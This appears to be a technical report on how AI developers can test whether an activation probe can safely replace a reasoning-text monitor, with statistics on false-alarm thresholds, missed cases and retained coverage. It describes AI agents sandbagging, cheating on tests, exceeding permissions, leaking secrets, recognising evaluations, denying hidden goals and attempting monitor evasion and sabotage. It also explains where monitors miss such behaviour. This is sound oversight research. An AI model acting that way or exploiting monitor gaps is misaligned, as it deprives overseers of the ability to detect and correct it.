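In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the new method, too few problems qualified after about step 600 to support any conclusion, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes.

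An inventory has the same problem. If the old monitor is a language model, it may give a different verdict when it reads the same transcript again, and some of its 80 catches will have passed the threshold by luck. If the developer uses the original verdicts, those lucky catches all count for the old monitor, while the new monitor is scored on a fresh run. Running the old monitor again gives a fairer baseline, even if it catches only 74 of the 80 the second time.

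### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. A monitor can work well without faithful reasoning and can fail with it, although people often treat faithfulness as a measure of how well a monitor will work.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. Its written working is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do the same sum can still follow it. They therefore measure monitorability directly and consider faithfulness only where it affects monitoring.

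The opposite can happen too. Li and colleagues asked three language models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict on DeepSeek-14B's analyses was right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models they assessed, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

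Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the underlying computation. When they suppressed a pattern of activations linked to one reasoning step, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The judges already had all the information they needed but failed to use it, so this connection did not help them.

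When an old monitor misses a case, the developer should check whether the evidence was in the text. If it was, a stronger monitoring model or clearer instructions might be enough. If it wasn't, there is more reason to try monitoring activations. Davies and Bearman likewise want developers to publish faithfulness scores separately from the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor. They recommend several faithfulness tests because no single test can detect every way text may misrepresent a model's computation.

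### Uses that an alarm count leaves out

People also read reasoning text to find problems they did not know to look for. Korbak and colleagues point out that this text can reveal a model's goals before the model does anything wrong. It can also expose faults in a test, such as a broken tool that made a capable agent fail, or an answer that the agent remembered from its training data.

This kind of discovery doesn't always require reasoning text. For example, OpenAI has used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then to judge whether the model had caused it. But it is important for this work to have a reader that can describe anything odd it finds. A probe can't do this because it has to be trained on examples, and people can't collect examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of.

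The developer can also measure how much the reasoning text helps reviewers judge alarms. One way is to show them a mix of true and false alarms, half with the reasoning text and half without, and compare how often they reach the right decision and how long they take.

Investigators also need to reconstruct incidents. A rising probe score could show when an agent began to misbehave, but not what it was trying to achieve or what it would have done next. Reasoning text is sometimes unclear about this too. In one report about misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original, as Davies and Bearman suggest.

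To include these uses in the inventory, the developer can check which conclusions in past investigations depended on the reasoning text. It can also compare its investigations with published reports, such as the six released with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, which covered unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. If investigators relied on the reasoning text in most cases, the developer may want to keep storing it even after it is no longer used to raise alarms.

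### Where test cases come from

The inventory alone will rarely contain enough serious cases for a test. Developers can add real incidents from elsewhere, train models to misbehave, stage situations that may lead a model to misbehave, or write transcripts themselves. Each source can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

**Real incidents** show what agents do in practice, and OpenAI tests its internal monitoring system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. But there are few serious incidents, and the known ones are only those that somebody detected. Most will also come from earlier versions of the agent, which is a particular problem for probes. Scripted transcripts have the same problem.

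**Models trained to misbehave** can supply hundreds of cases. For instance, the developer trains a copy of the agent to cheat and records what it does. The extra training also changes the model's activations, so a probe may learn to recognise the altered model instead of the cheating. It will then do very well on the test but badly in use. The developer can check for this by running the probe on transcripts where the altered model behaved properly. If those also score high, the probe is detecting the effects of the extra training.

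**Staged scenarios** put an unaltered model in a simulated environment that gives it an incentive to misbehave. The main difficulty is that the model may recognise the test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. AI Productivity gives lower figures from OpenAI for older models: 10% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.1 in standard evaluations. These figures come from different tests, so the difference may not be a trend. If graders look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning text, their counts will also become less reliable as that text becomes less informative.

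A model that recognises a test may behave well, which leaves the developer with few examples of misbehaviour. Test recognition can also make the remaining examples misleading. If all the misbehaviour examples come from staged scenarios and all the harmless ones come from ordinary traffic, a probe could separate them by detecting whether the model had recognised a test, not whether it had misbehaved. Every staged scenario therefore needs a harmless version that looks equally artificial.

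More realistic scenarios also help. AI Productivity reports that GPT-5 was much less likely to recognize evaluations as tests when they were based on production use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods.

Some staged scenarios tell the model to misbehave. This produces cases reliably, but the activations may reflect obedience to an instruction rather than the model's own decision to break a rule. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Such tests measure what a model can do but provide little evidence of how often it would do it unprompted.

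**Scripted transcripts** take the least work to produce. A person or another language model writes an account of an agent misbehaving, and the developer gives it to the monitors. This works reasonably well for a reasoning monitor if the script resembles the agent's usual style. It is much less suitable for a probe, because the model whose activations the probe uses has only read about the misbehavior and hasn't misbehaved itself.

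In a standard Transformer, the activations at each token depend on the text up to that point. If a model rereads its own complete transcript, its activations will be almost identical to those it had while writing. If it reads somebody else's transcript, its activations come from processing text that it might never have written. A probe that detects the decision to cheat may then find nothing, because the model made no such decision. Another probe might raise an alarm just because the text contains the word "cheat".

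Li and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it reread its own reasoning on 200 security tasks, and trained probes to detect whether the reasoning included particular steps. The probes had average AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. The probes' advantage over those classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model. Developers should be cautious about high scores like these, because they could mean only that a probe has picked up what the text says.

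When the developer feeds an old catch from the inventory to a new version of the agent, the new version is processing a transcript it didn't write. A better test is to give the new version the original task and see whether it misbehaves again, but often it won't. The developer should therefore collect at least some cases that the current model wrote, and compare the probe's detection rate on those with its rate on older and scripted transcripts.

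Results from different sources should stay separate. If a probe catches 270 of 300 scripted cases and 50 of 100 staged ones, its combined detection rate is 80%, but that figure depends mainly on having three times as many scripted cases as staged ones. The separate rates of 90% and 50% are more informative, and the gap between them needs an explanation before anyone relies on the probe.

### The misses that nobody reviewed

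In medical research, verification bias arises when doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients who have already tested positive. Patients the test missed usually don't get that examination, so the test appears better than it is. Monitoring systems have the same problem by design. For example, OpenAI's internal monitor sends human reviewers only the interactions that appear problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

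In the running example, the reasoning monitor caught 80 cases and the probe caught 75, including 60 of the same ones. Suppose there were also 25 cases that both missed, making 120 in total. The detection rates depend heavily on which cases the developer includes:

| Cases in the test set | Number | Reasoning monitor's detection rate | Probe's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the reasoning monitor flagged | 80 | 100% | 75% |
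| Those either monitor flagged | 95 | 84% | 79% |
| All misbehaviour | 120 | 67% | 63% |

A test set made only from the old monitor's catches makes that monitor look perfect. The probe appears to be 25 percentage points worse, when the real difference is about 4. The test also omits the 15 cases that only the probe caught. Reviewing both monitors' alarms corrects most of the error in the comparison but still makes both look better than they are.

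Staff reports help only a little. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor identified every incident that employees had reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and a case that is hard for a monitor to detect may be just as hard for the person using the agent to notice.

The remedy is to review a random sample of transcripts that the old monitor did not flag. This takes a lot of time when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the 120 cases occurred among 100,000 transcripts, and the reasoning monitor flagged 1,080 of these: its 80 catches and 1,000 false alarms. The other 98,920 contain the 40 cases it missed, or about one in every 2,500. If a review takes ten minutes, finding one missed case will take about 400 hours on average, so a full-time reviewer would find four or five in a year.

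A smaller sample gives only a rough estimate. The developer might review 5,000 transcripts, which would take more than 800 hours, and find two cases of misbehaviour. Scaling up gives an estimate of 40 missed cases, which happens to be correct. But because the estimate is based on only two cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 143. The old monitor's detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

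Finding no cases in the sample would not show that none were missed. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n items contains no cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 5,000 transcripts, that limit is 0.06%, which still allows for about 59 missed cases and a detection rate as low as 57%.

The developer can find more missed cases for the same effort by sampling more heavily where misbehaviour seems more likely. Signals could include user complaints, unusual commands or a high score from an action-only monitor. Suppose these signals pick out 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts, which contain 20 of the 40 missed cases. If the developer reviews a random 1,000 of the 2,000, that sample would contain about ten missed cases. Each case found counts as two in the overall estimate, because the developer reviewed half the group. Reviewing 2,000 random transcripts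 from all the unflagged traffic would probably find only one case, or none.

Some of the sample must still come from the transcripts that looked ordinary, or the estimate will depend on the assumption that nothing is wrong with them. The developer should also avoid relying on the new probe's score to choose what to review, because that would fill the test set with misses that the probe is good at catching and bias the comparison towards the new monitor instead of the old one.

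A language model could do the first round of reviewing at much lower cost, as long as people check a portion of what it passes as well as what it flags. The model may miss the same problems as the monitor, and graders often disagree about difficult cases. Random review also reduces privacy, because people will read many transcripts in which nothing went wrong. However, the developer needs thousands of these harmless transcripts to measure false-alarm rates.

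## Setting alarm thresholds so that the comparison is fair

In the running example, the reasoning monitor caught 80 cases and raised 1,000 false alarms over 100,000 transcripts. The probe's 75 catches would be a much worse result with 3,000 false alarms than with 200, so the developer has to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The developer also has to count cases the same way for both monitors and score both at the same moment.

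### Why AUROC cannot settle the choice

Reviewing the reasoning monitor's 1,080 alarms takes 180 hours at ten minutes each. A developer with only that much review time has to run the probe at a threshold that raises about as many alarms. AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would raise too many alarms for the developer to review.

Suppose two monitors each score ten bad cases and many harmless ones. Monitor A scores eight of the bad cases above every harmless case and the other two in the middle of the harmless scores. Its AUROC is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.9. Monitor B scores all ten bad cases above exactly 90% of the harmless ones, so its AUROC is also 0.9. If reviewers can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5%, monitor A catches eight of the ten bad cases and monitor B catches none, because monitor B scores 10% of the harmless cases above every bad one.

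### Matching the false-alarm rates

Some reasoning monitors return only a yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, faced the same problem when comparing activation monitors for harmful requests with the model's own refusals. They set each activation monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. At that rate, monitors that used the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for refusals. Part of this difference arose because the researchers counted refusals by matching words and missed some. A developer can compare a probe with a yes-or-no reasoning monitor in the same way, by measuring the monitor's false-alarm rate and setting the probe's threshold to match it.

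The method also helps when the reasoning monitor does give scores, because language models tend to give only a few distinct scores. *A False Average* (2026) set a reasoning monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on honest work, which should have flagged about 5% of that work. Most scores fell between 0.0 and 0.1, and many were tied at the threshold. The actual false-alarm rate was 8% for two of the agents and 26% for a third.

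Suppose a monitor gives 740 of 1,000 harmless transcripts a score of 0, gives 250 a score of 1, and scores the other ten higher. Flagging scores of 1 or more produces a false-alarm rate of 26%, and flagging only scores above 1 produces 1%, so no threshold gives 5%. The developer should first find out which rates the reasoning monitor can produce, choose one that the reviewers can handle, and then set the probe's threshold to match it. Probe scores have many decimal places and rarely tie, so the probe can match that rate closely.

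If the replacement consists of several probes, such as one each for cheating, exceeding permissions and deception, the limit should apply to their combined alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, gives an example in which seven detectors, each set to a 10% false-alarm rate, would together send 47% of harmless cases to review.

Setting two monitors to the same false alarm rate can show that a substitute needing little compute is much worse. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model's solutions to maths problems, using either a separate model trained to check each step or the small model's own confidence in the words it wrote, which takes almost no extra compute. With both set to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the separate model caught more than 90% of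 the wrong ones and the confidence signal caught about half. The confidence signal is not a trained probe, so we can't predict from this result how well a probe would do.

### Counting by step or by task

A reasoning monitor that reads a finished transcript gives one verdict for the whole task. A probe can give a score at every step, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of n harmless steps has a probability p of raising one, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for a 5% rate per step:

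| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. If 5% of steps set off the probe, the share of ten-step tasks that set it off at least once could range from 5%, if the same few tasks set it off at every step, to 50%, if no task set it off twice. The developer therefore has to measure the rate per task, because it cannot be calculated from the rate per step.

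In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave an agent a secret, such as a password-like token, and had another agent press it for up to 20 rounds to reveal the secret. A probe scored the first agent before each call to the model, with a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless conversations. The probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). But it also flagged 59% of the conversations in which the agent never gave in. Those agents made a median of 23 calls each, and at 5% per call, independent alarms would have flagged about 69% of their conversations.

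When Raghav raised the threshold until only about 5% of the harmless conversations set off an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking conversations, or 26%. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold using the test conversations. A threshold chosen on the probe's training conversations flagged 29% of the harmless test conversations instead of 5%.

Which unit to use depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm sends a single step to a reviewer, the rate per step determines the reviewer's workload. If an alarm pauses the agent, as in the worksheet for the imaginary coding agent, the developer should count whole tasks and can set the threshold using the probe's highest score in each task. The harmless tasks in the sample should be about as long as those in live use.

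### Comparing the monitors at the same moment

Some monitors review an agent's work only after it has finished. OpenAI's internal monitor, for example, reviews coding sessions within 30 minutes after they end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A probe can score each command before it runs. Catching a harmful action before it does damage is more valuable than catching it afterwards, but the earlier monitor has less information.

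In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure whose start is easy to locate, in which a model begins repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. A rule that flagged any response reaching the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never warn of the failure in advance. The researchers also trained probes on different layers of one model. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the repetition as the probe at the worst layer.

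The same problem occurs with agents. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limited several monitors to the same 10% false-alarm rate, counted per run. Two of the older methods caught at least 81% of failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended. In Raghav's development tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for identifying the call that was about to leak the secret and 0.75 one call earlier.

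For a fair comparison, the developer should give the reasoning monitor only the text that existed when the probe produced its score. If the developer plans to use the two monitors at different moments, it should also test each at its planned moment and report how much harm the agent could have done by then.

The monitors must also be meant to detect the same thing. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a probe on a small model had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting whether an agent had encountered an attack, but only 0.63 for detecting which of the attacked agents would go along with it. A developer who tested the probe on a mix of attacked and ordinary runs could wrongly conclude that it was good at detecting which agents would go along with an attack.

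### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, the developer runs the monitor on a sample of harmless cases and looks at the scores. If the developer chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms in the sample within the limit, the true false-alarm rate may still exceed the limit, because the sample may happen to contain too few high scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with a limit of 5%, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of the simulations.

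The developer can avoid this by choosing a stricter threshold, provided the sample is large enough. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The strictest threshold that a sample of m harmless cases can supply is its highest score. Call c the score that a share α of all harmless cases would exceed. The threshold is too low only if none of the m cases scored above c. Each case has a probability of 1 − α of scoring no higher than c, so for independent cases the probability that all of them do so is (1 − α)ᵐ. The developer needs

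(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 harmless cases. A 10% rate requires 29, and the 1% rate in the running example requires 299. This is the earlier 3/n rule solved for n, since 3/59 is about 5%.

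With only 59 harmless cases, the developer has to use the highest score as the threshold, which may be too high to catch much. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. One of Gao's tests had 372 harmless cases, and the 12th highest score was enough to certify a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Only 11 of the 372 cases, or 3%, scored above it. The observed rate has to be below 5% for the developer to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5%.

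The cases must be independent and must come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will face. If the developer is counting tasks, 59 attempts at one task count as one case. The certificate stops applying if the traffic changes, so the developer has to set the threshold again after a model update.

Some methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate will stay within the limit on average over many possible samples, although the threshold set from any one sample may produce a rate above it. This allows a slightly lower threshold, so the monitor catches more. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough cases to support it. With either guarantee, two monitors with certified thresholds may still have different false-alarm rates in the test, so the developer should report the actual rates and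 compare detection at the same false-alarm rate.

### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

In a study published in October 2026, Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, examined whether activation monitors with good AUROCs would work as alarms. Gao proposes a "contract" with eight fields that a developer should fill in before the test. The right-hand column below applies the contract to the imaginary coding agent.

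| Field | What the developer fixes | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect | Cheating on tests or exceeding permissions |
| Observability | What a rival without activations can see at the same moment | The transcript so far, including the reasoning text |
| Identity | What must not appear in both the training and test data | The same task or incident |
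| Timing | When the monitor gives its score | Before each command runs |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One whole task |
| Comparator | The rival monitor, with its data and computing power | The old reasoning monitor |
| Calibration | The cases and the rule that set the threshold | At least 299 separate harmless tasks, for a 1% rate |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and the harm of a wrong intervention | Ten minutes of review per alarm, plus the agent's lost time |

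Gao distinguishes three levels of claim. The lowest, representation accessibility, requires only that a probe rank new cases well. The next, restricted predictive value, requires the activations to improve on a competitive baseline given the same text at the same moment. The highest, alarm-policy validity, also requires a threshold fixed in advance on independent cases, an acceptable false-alarm rate in the test, and enough bad cases to measure detection. A developer who wants to replace a working monitor needs evidence at the highest level.

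The four settings had different targets. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In the second, it had to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether an agent would fail a task in a web browser. These are the results for monitors that combined text and activations:

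| Setting | Harmless cases for the threshold | AUROC | Detection at the 5% budget | Detection at the 10% budget | Highest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | Restricted predictive value |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | Representation accessibility |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

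None of the four reached the highest level. In the first two settings, the monitors missed roughly a third of the cases at the 5% budget despite their high AUROCs. The cautious thresholds explain some of these misses, because the actual false-alarm rates were only 0.7% and 2.4%. But when Gao removed the safety margin from the activation-only monitor for refusals, its detection at the nominal 5% threshold rose only from 72% to 75%.

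On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case consists of ten attempts at the same task. Gao chose this unit to represent a system that may retry a task. The threshold had to keep false alarms low across all the harmless attempts in a case, which give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm than a single attempt would.

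The thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate also failed on AgentDojo, where the actual rates were between 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample of 100 harmless cases was large enough, so the likely cause was a difference between those cases and the test cases, which a certificate does not protect against. For the main activation monitor, Gao calculated that an overshoot this large would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the two sets were alike.

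The fourth setting had only 23 harmless cases, and certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. The developer of a real system would have had to stop before the test. Gao set no threshold and recorded no detection rate. The monitor raised no alarms, and therefore no false ones, but Gao did not count this as a success.

Gao also found a case where choosing the monitor with the higher AUROC would have been a mistake. Training the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

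Activations did improve detection in two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to a text-based monitor increased detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, and of refusals from 61% to 72%. The refusal result is more convincing because the combined monitor also raised fewer false alarms. For high-stakes requests, it raised about twice as many as the text monitor, though both rates were below 1%. The text monitor in that setting was also a simple word-based one.

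The study has one author and used small models, with 3 billion parameters in the refusal test and 7 billion in the two agent tests. AgentDojo's 38 bad cases were below the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. The first two settings reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had seen, and no setting compared a probe with a monitor that read an agent's reasoning text. The results are good evidence that AUROC can mislead, but they don't show how often a probe would fail as a replacement on a larger model.

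### Whether activations add information

Gao also sets out a limit on what any activation monitor can contribute. A model computes its activations from the text it has received and written so far. If O is that text and f is the fixed model, the activations are A = f(O). Someone with the text and a copy of the model could compute the same activations, so any alarm rule based on A is also a rule based on O. In the notation of information theory,

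I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is whether the misbehaviour happens. Once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. A probe can make information easier to use, but it cannot add any.

This limit assumes a text monitor with unlimited ability, which could reproduce everything the model computes. Real monitors are far less capable. If a model works out a plan without writing it down, a reasoning monitor would have to work out the same plan from the same text, while a probe might find signs of it in the activations. The limit also applies only if both monitors have the same text. A probe can add information to an action-only monitor, because the activations may depend on reasoning text that such a monitor never receives.

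Text monitors can sometimes find most of what a probe finds. In identifying the call that would leak the secret in Raghav's test conversations, a language model without special training had an AUROC of 0.75, and the probe had 0.98. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the same labelled examples as the probe, reached 0.96, so most of the probe's advantage came from its training examples. Mishra and colleagues also found that probes on the activations at the end of a request did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same data. A developer should include a trained text classifier in the comparison, because otherwise it may credit the activations with a gain that came from the labelled examples.

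A transcript alone is not enough to identify a lie when the truth depends on which model wrote it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models so that only one had a particular hidden goal, then had both deny having it. The transcripts had the same structure, but one denial was a lie. A probe on the models' activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a threshold set beforehand it caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-alarm rate. Activations also reflect the model's weights, which a monitor that reads only the transcript has no access to. This result is consistent with Gao's argument, which concerns one known model.

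The same researchers' probes had a much smaller advantage at detecting sabotage by agents. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest action-only monitor. The researchers counted every step after the sabotage began as a separate bad case, so a monitor could score well by recognising sabotage already under way.

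## Comparing the two monitors on the same cases

Once both monitors have the same false-alarm rate, the developer can run them on the same misbehaviour cases and compare their verdicts on each one. The developer needs to have matched the rates recently, because a model update can make them differ again. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that an unchanged probe flagged safe prompts about 2.2 times as often after an update to one small model.

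The 120 cases in the running example are too few for a reliable comparison. Suppose instead that a developer runs a reasoning monitor and a probe on 400 cases of misbehaviour by a coding agent. These numbers are invented:

| | Probe catches | Probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning monitor catches** | 272 | 48 | 320 |
| **Reasoning monitor misses** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **Total** | 320 | 80 | 400 |

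Both monitors have a detection rate of 80%, but if the developer switches to the probe, the developer will miss 48 (15%) of the 320 cases that the reasoning monitor caught. The usual statistical tests cannot detect this loss, because the probe also catches 48 cases that the reasoning monitor missed, and the tests measure only the difference between these two counts.

### Testing the net difference

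McNemar's test (1947) compares two methods on the same cases. It uses only the cases on which they disagree, since the others favour neither. Let b be the number of cases that only the old monitor catches and c the number that only the new one catches. If the true detection rates are equal, each disagreement is equally likely to count towards b or c.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether a cheaper way of running a language model has made it less accurate. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Here b and c are both 48, which gives a p-value of about 0.54, so the test finds no sign that the probe is worse. McNemar's original statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), is zero, as it would be whenever each monitor caught the same number of cases that the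 other missed, whether that number was 2 or 100.

A high p-value does not show that two monitors are equally good. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, it may only mean that the test was too small. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the test detects a real drop:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/p))

Here δ is the true drop in the detection rate, N is the number of cases, p is the share of cases on which the monitors disagree, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 400 cases, 24% disagreement and a true drop of 5 percentage points, the power is about 65%, so the test would miss such a drop about one time in three.

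A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a margin before the test and then calculates how large the net loss could plausibly be. The new monitor passes only if that figure is below the margin. For n cases that both monitors have judged,

net loss = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the net loss is 0 and the standard error is √96/400, or 2.45 percentage points. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 × 2.45, or about 4.0 points. This is below the 5-point margin, so the probe passes. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, allows only a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass. That raises the bound to 4.8 points, and the probe still passes.

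An equivalence test also rules out the new monitor being much better, because the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin on both sides. Here the interval runs from −4.8 to +4.8 points, so the developer could correctly report equivalent detection rates for the two monitors even though the new one misses 48 cases that the old one caught.

These calculations depend on using the same cases for both monitors. If the developer treated the two 80% figures as results from separate samples, the standard error would be 2.83 points and the stricter bound would be 5.5, which fails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the differences case by case. When two systems tend to do well on the same cases, this paired analysis is more precise without requiring more data.

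### Retained coverage and its confidence interval

Retained coverage measures the loss directly. It is the probability that the new monitor catches a case, given that the old one does:

R = P(new catches | old catches)

The estimate is a/(a + b), where a is the number of cases that both catch. In the example it is 272/320, or 85%.

Researchers who study software updates arrived at the same measure. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) is about people who learn when to trust an AI system and then receive a more accurate version that makes unfamiliar mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) calls the measure "backward trust compatibility" and recommends also reporting the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too. Of the 80 cases the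 probe misses, the reasoning monitor also misses 32, or 40%, so the other 60% of the probe's misses are new.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the negative flip rate, which divides the lost cases by all cases and here gives 48/400, or 12%. This rate is less useful for judging a replacement because it is always small when the old monitor caught few cases. If the old monitor had caught only 20 of the 400 cases and the probe lost all 20, the negative flip rate would be only 5%, even though retained coverage would be zero.

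The exact confidence interval treats the number of old catches, m, as fixed and the number lost, k, as a binomial count. The limits for the true share lost, q, are the values that satisfy

P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower limit

P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper limit

where X is the number lost out of m if each has probability q. Standard statistical software solves these equations. For 48 lost out of 320, the limits are 11.3% and 19.4%, so retained coverage is between 80.6% and 88.7%.

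Even an unchanged monitor may not repeat all of its own catches. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same simple credit-risk model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was the same, but the second model got right only 94.5% of the cases that the first had got right. The reasoning monitor in the running example repeated only 74 of its 80 catches, or 92.5%, on a second run. At that rate, rerunning it would lose 24 of the 320 catches here, about half of the 48 that the probe lost. The developer can reduce this noise by running the old monitor several times and counting as old catches only the cases that it flags in most runs.

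### When the net difference is enough

Equal detection rates sometimes do mean that little has changed. *Clinical and Analytical Performance of the BD Onclarity HPV Assay* (Bonde, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) compared a newer test for human papillomavirus (HPV) with an established one. Among 122 women who had or developed cervical cancer or its more advanced precursors, each test caught 113 cases. Both tests caught 111 of the same cases, so retained coverage was 98%, and the newer test missed only two cases that the established one caught.

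When the monitors disagree more often, the net difference is enough only if the lost and gained cases are interchangeable. They should be equally harmful and involve similar behaviour, and nothing else in the system should depend on which ones the monitor catches. Two reasoning monitors that use different language models might meet these conditions if they disagree only about borderline cases of cheating on tests. A reasoning monitor and a probe probably won't, because they use different evidence. Similarly, *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* warns that the extra cases a new diagnostic test finds are likely to differ in kind from those existing tests found, so doctors cannot assume that treating them does as much good.

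Every lost case matters if the behaviour could cause serious harm, or if other safeguards rely on the old monitor to catch it. Srivastava and colleagues describe a company that scans expense receipts with text-recognition software and checks the results against a list of fake business names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. When engineers retrain the software on more data, its overall accuracy improves, but it starts reading the zeros as letters. The fake name no longer matches the list, so the fraudulent receipt goes through.

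The developer should also read the cases that the old monitor caught and the probe missed. At ten minutes each, 48 transcripts take eight hours, which is little compared with the work of collecting 400 cases. If the 48 have nothing obvious in common, the developer has some reason to accept a probe that gains as many cases as it loses. If most of them involve the same trick, an agent could use it to get past the probe repeatedly.

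### How many old catches the test needs

The best result a developer can hope for is that the probe loses none of the old catches. The formula that gave the number of harmless cases for a threshold then gives the number of old catches needed to rule out a given loss with 95% confidence. If the probe loses one case, the test needs more than half as many catches again:

| Loss to rule out | Old catches needed if none is lost | If one is lost |
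|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 2% or more | 149 | 236 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The table counts the cases the old monitor caught, not all misbehaviour cases. If the old monitor detects 80% of cases, the developer needs about 374 cases to get 299 catches.

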